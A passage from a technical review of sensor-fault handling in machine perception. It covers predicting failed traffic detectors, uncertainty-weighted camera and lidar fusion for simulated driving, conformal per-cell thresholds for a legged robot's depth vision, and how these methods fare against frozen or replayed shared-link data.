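The method predicts a failed detector's contribution to the summary from the detectors that still work. On one road network, combining detectors cut the forecast error by 42.9% compared with forecasting each one separately. With half the detectors sending no data, the ordinary combined model was 7.4% worse than separate forecasts, while the new method was still 42.0% better. The new method did not measurably reduce accuracy when every detector was working.

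These results depend on an accurate list of failed detectors. Shabanpour and colleagues assume that the monitoring system has one, because it registers when a detector stops transmitting. That assumption holds for a dead battery but not for a stuck gauge or a link that repeats old values.

### Giving doubtful sensors less weight

Some systems estimate how reliable each sensor is from the readings themselves. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a simulated car with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. During training, software damaged the data and scored the damage to each point from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The network learned to give damaged points higher uncertainty. For several of its outputs, the target uncertainty for a destroyed point was about 20 times that for an untouched one.

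The system uses this estimate in two ways. It reduces the influence of uncertain areas within each sensor's data, so mud on one part of the lens needn't discredit the whole picture. It also divides its trust between the sensors:

$$t_{\text{camera}} = \frac{e^{-\eta_c s_c}}{e^{-\eta_c s_c} + e^{-\eta_l s_l}}, \qquad t_{\text{lidar}} = 1 - t_{\text{camera}}.$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_l$ summarise the uncertainty in the camera and lidar data, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_l$ are learned constants. A further adjustment keeps the trust in each sensor at or above 15%.

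Tao and colleagues scored driving from 0 to 100, combining the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. With a damaged camera, their system scored 42.6, compared with 32.1 for an existing system that combines the same sensors without estimating their reliability. With both sensors damaged, the scores were 38.2 and 24.5. The main tests used new routes but the same 13 types of damage as training.

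The reliability estimate responded much more to some faults than to others. A complete loss of the camera signal raised the camera's uncertainty to 37.5 times its clean value, but a colour shift raised it only to 1.1 times. Tao and colleagues haven't established whether the colour shift affects the driving.

The system also sets its trust in each sensor relative to the other, so if the terms $\eta_c s_c$ and $\eta_l s_l$ rise by the same amount, the split between them stays the same. As Tao and colleagues damaged both sensors more severely, the weight on the lidar data fell sharply while the weight on the camera data kept growing. To cover such cases, the system also reports an overall uncertainty about its planned path, which a safety controller could use to slow or stop the car.

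### A conformal threshold for robot vision

The vision system in Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, looks for disagreement within a single image. It helps a four-legged robot cross obstacles using a camera that measures depth. A network divides each image into 24 cells, and each cell produces its own prediction of the same 64-number summary of the whole scene. The system compares each prediction $\hat{u}_\ell$ with the median of the other 23:

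$$s_\ell = \big\lVert \hat{u}_\ell - \operatorname{median}_{j \ne \ell}\, \hat{u}_j \big\rVert.$$

It discards a cell if this score exceeds the cell's threshold. If the corruption affects no more than 11 cells, most of the predictions used to calculate each median are still clean.

The thresholds come from conformal calibration, which needs only clean data. Suppose we have $n$ scores from clean images and want a threshold that a new clean score will exceed at most 1% of the time. We assume that the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$. If the threshold is the $k$th smallest old score, the probability that the new one exceeds it is at most

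$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Kirdwichai and colleagues used about 3,500 clean images. With $n = 3{,}500$, choosing $k = 3{,}466$ gives a probability just under 1%. They used the 99th percentile, which is almost the same value. The calculation works for any distribution of scores, not only a bell curve.

The exchangeability assumption is easy to violate. Successive frames from one run are similar, so Kirdwichai and colleagues took only one frame from each simulated run. But discarding cells changes how the robot moves and therefore which frames it records next, so they describe the calibration as approximate. A camera that ages after calibration would also violate the assumption.

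The 1% limit applies to how often the system discards a clean cell. With 24 cells, up to 24% of clean images could lose at least one, so training also included images with missing cells. The calibration does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of corrupted cells.

In simulation, the robot completed 74% of courses under the most severe corruption tested, although it hadn't been trained on any corruption. Existing designs that had been trained on some kinds of corruption completed 37% when they faced other kinds. The new system also has a different image encoder, so the gain doesn't come from the thresholds alone.

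Corruption that moves all the predictions together can escape detection, as Kirdwichai and colleagues acknowledge. If it adds the same amount to every $\hat{u}_\ell$, the median moves by that amount too, and every score stays the same. If widespread corruption does make the predictions disagree, and more than 18 cells exceed their thresholds, the system discards only the six worst and uses the other 18, at least 13 of which have also failed the test. This keeps some visual information available to the robot, but an alarm system with that many failed cells should probably send a fault warning instead.

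### Shared faults that look normal

A common-cause fault is hardest to catch when every channel still looks normal. For example, if all of a plant's sensors share one communications link, the link could freeze and keep repeating the last normal readings, or it could replay an ordinary hour from the day before. No experiment above tested all the methods on these two faults, but each method's procedure shows how it would respond.

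| Method | Frozen on normal readings | Replay of an ordinary hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Misses it if the classifier is confident | Same |
| Confidence cut-off for one input | Misses it if the classifier is confident | Same |
| KS(conf) | Can catch it if confidence normally varies | Misses it if the replayed confidence values are typical |
| Comparison with neighbouring sensors | Needs sensors that don't use the link | Same |
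| Workaround for declared failures | Not activated, because data still arrive | Same |
| Reliability estimates from the readings | Probably miss it, because the data look undamaged | Same |
| Disagreement within one image | Misses it, because the image is consistent | Same |

Several channels can each look normal while their combination doesn't. If the link replayed different hours for different sensors, for example, a tank's level might rise while its inflow reads zero. Software that checks physical relations between channels could catch this, but it would miss a replay of the same hour for every sensor, because those relations would still hold. If the replayed hour is statistically identical to a normal one, no test that uses only those readings can do better than chance.

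A counter added to each reading by the sensor would expose both faults, because old counter values would reappear, and it would add almost no delay. However, it would not help when the shared fault is in the sensors themselves, such as a low supply voltage that slightly shifts all their readings before they reach the link. Detecting that requires a measurement with a different power supply and a different route to the software. Klymenko's second channel identified most drifts correctly, but only in a simulation where the channel never failed.
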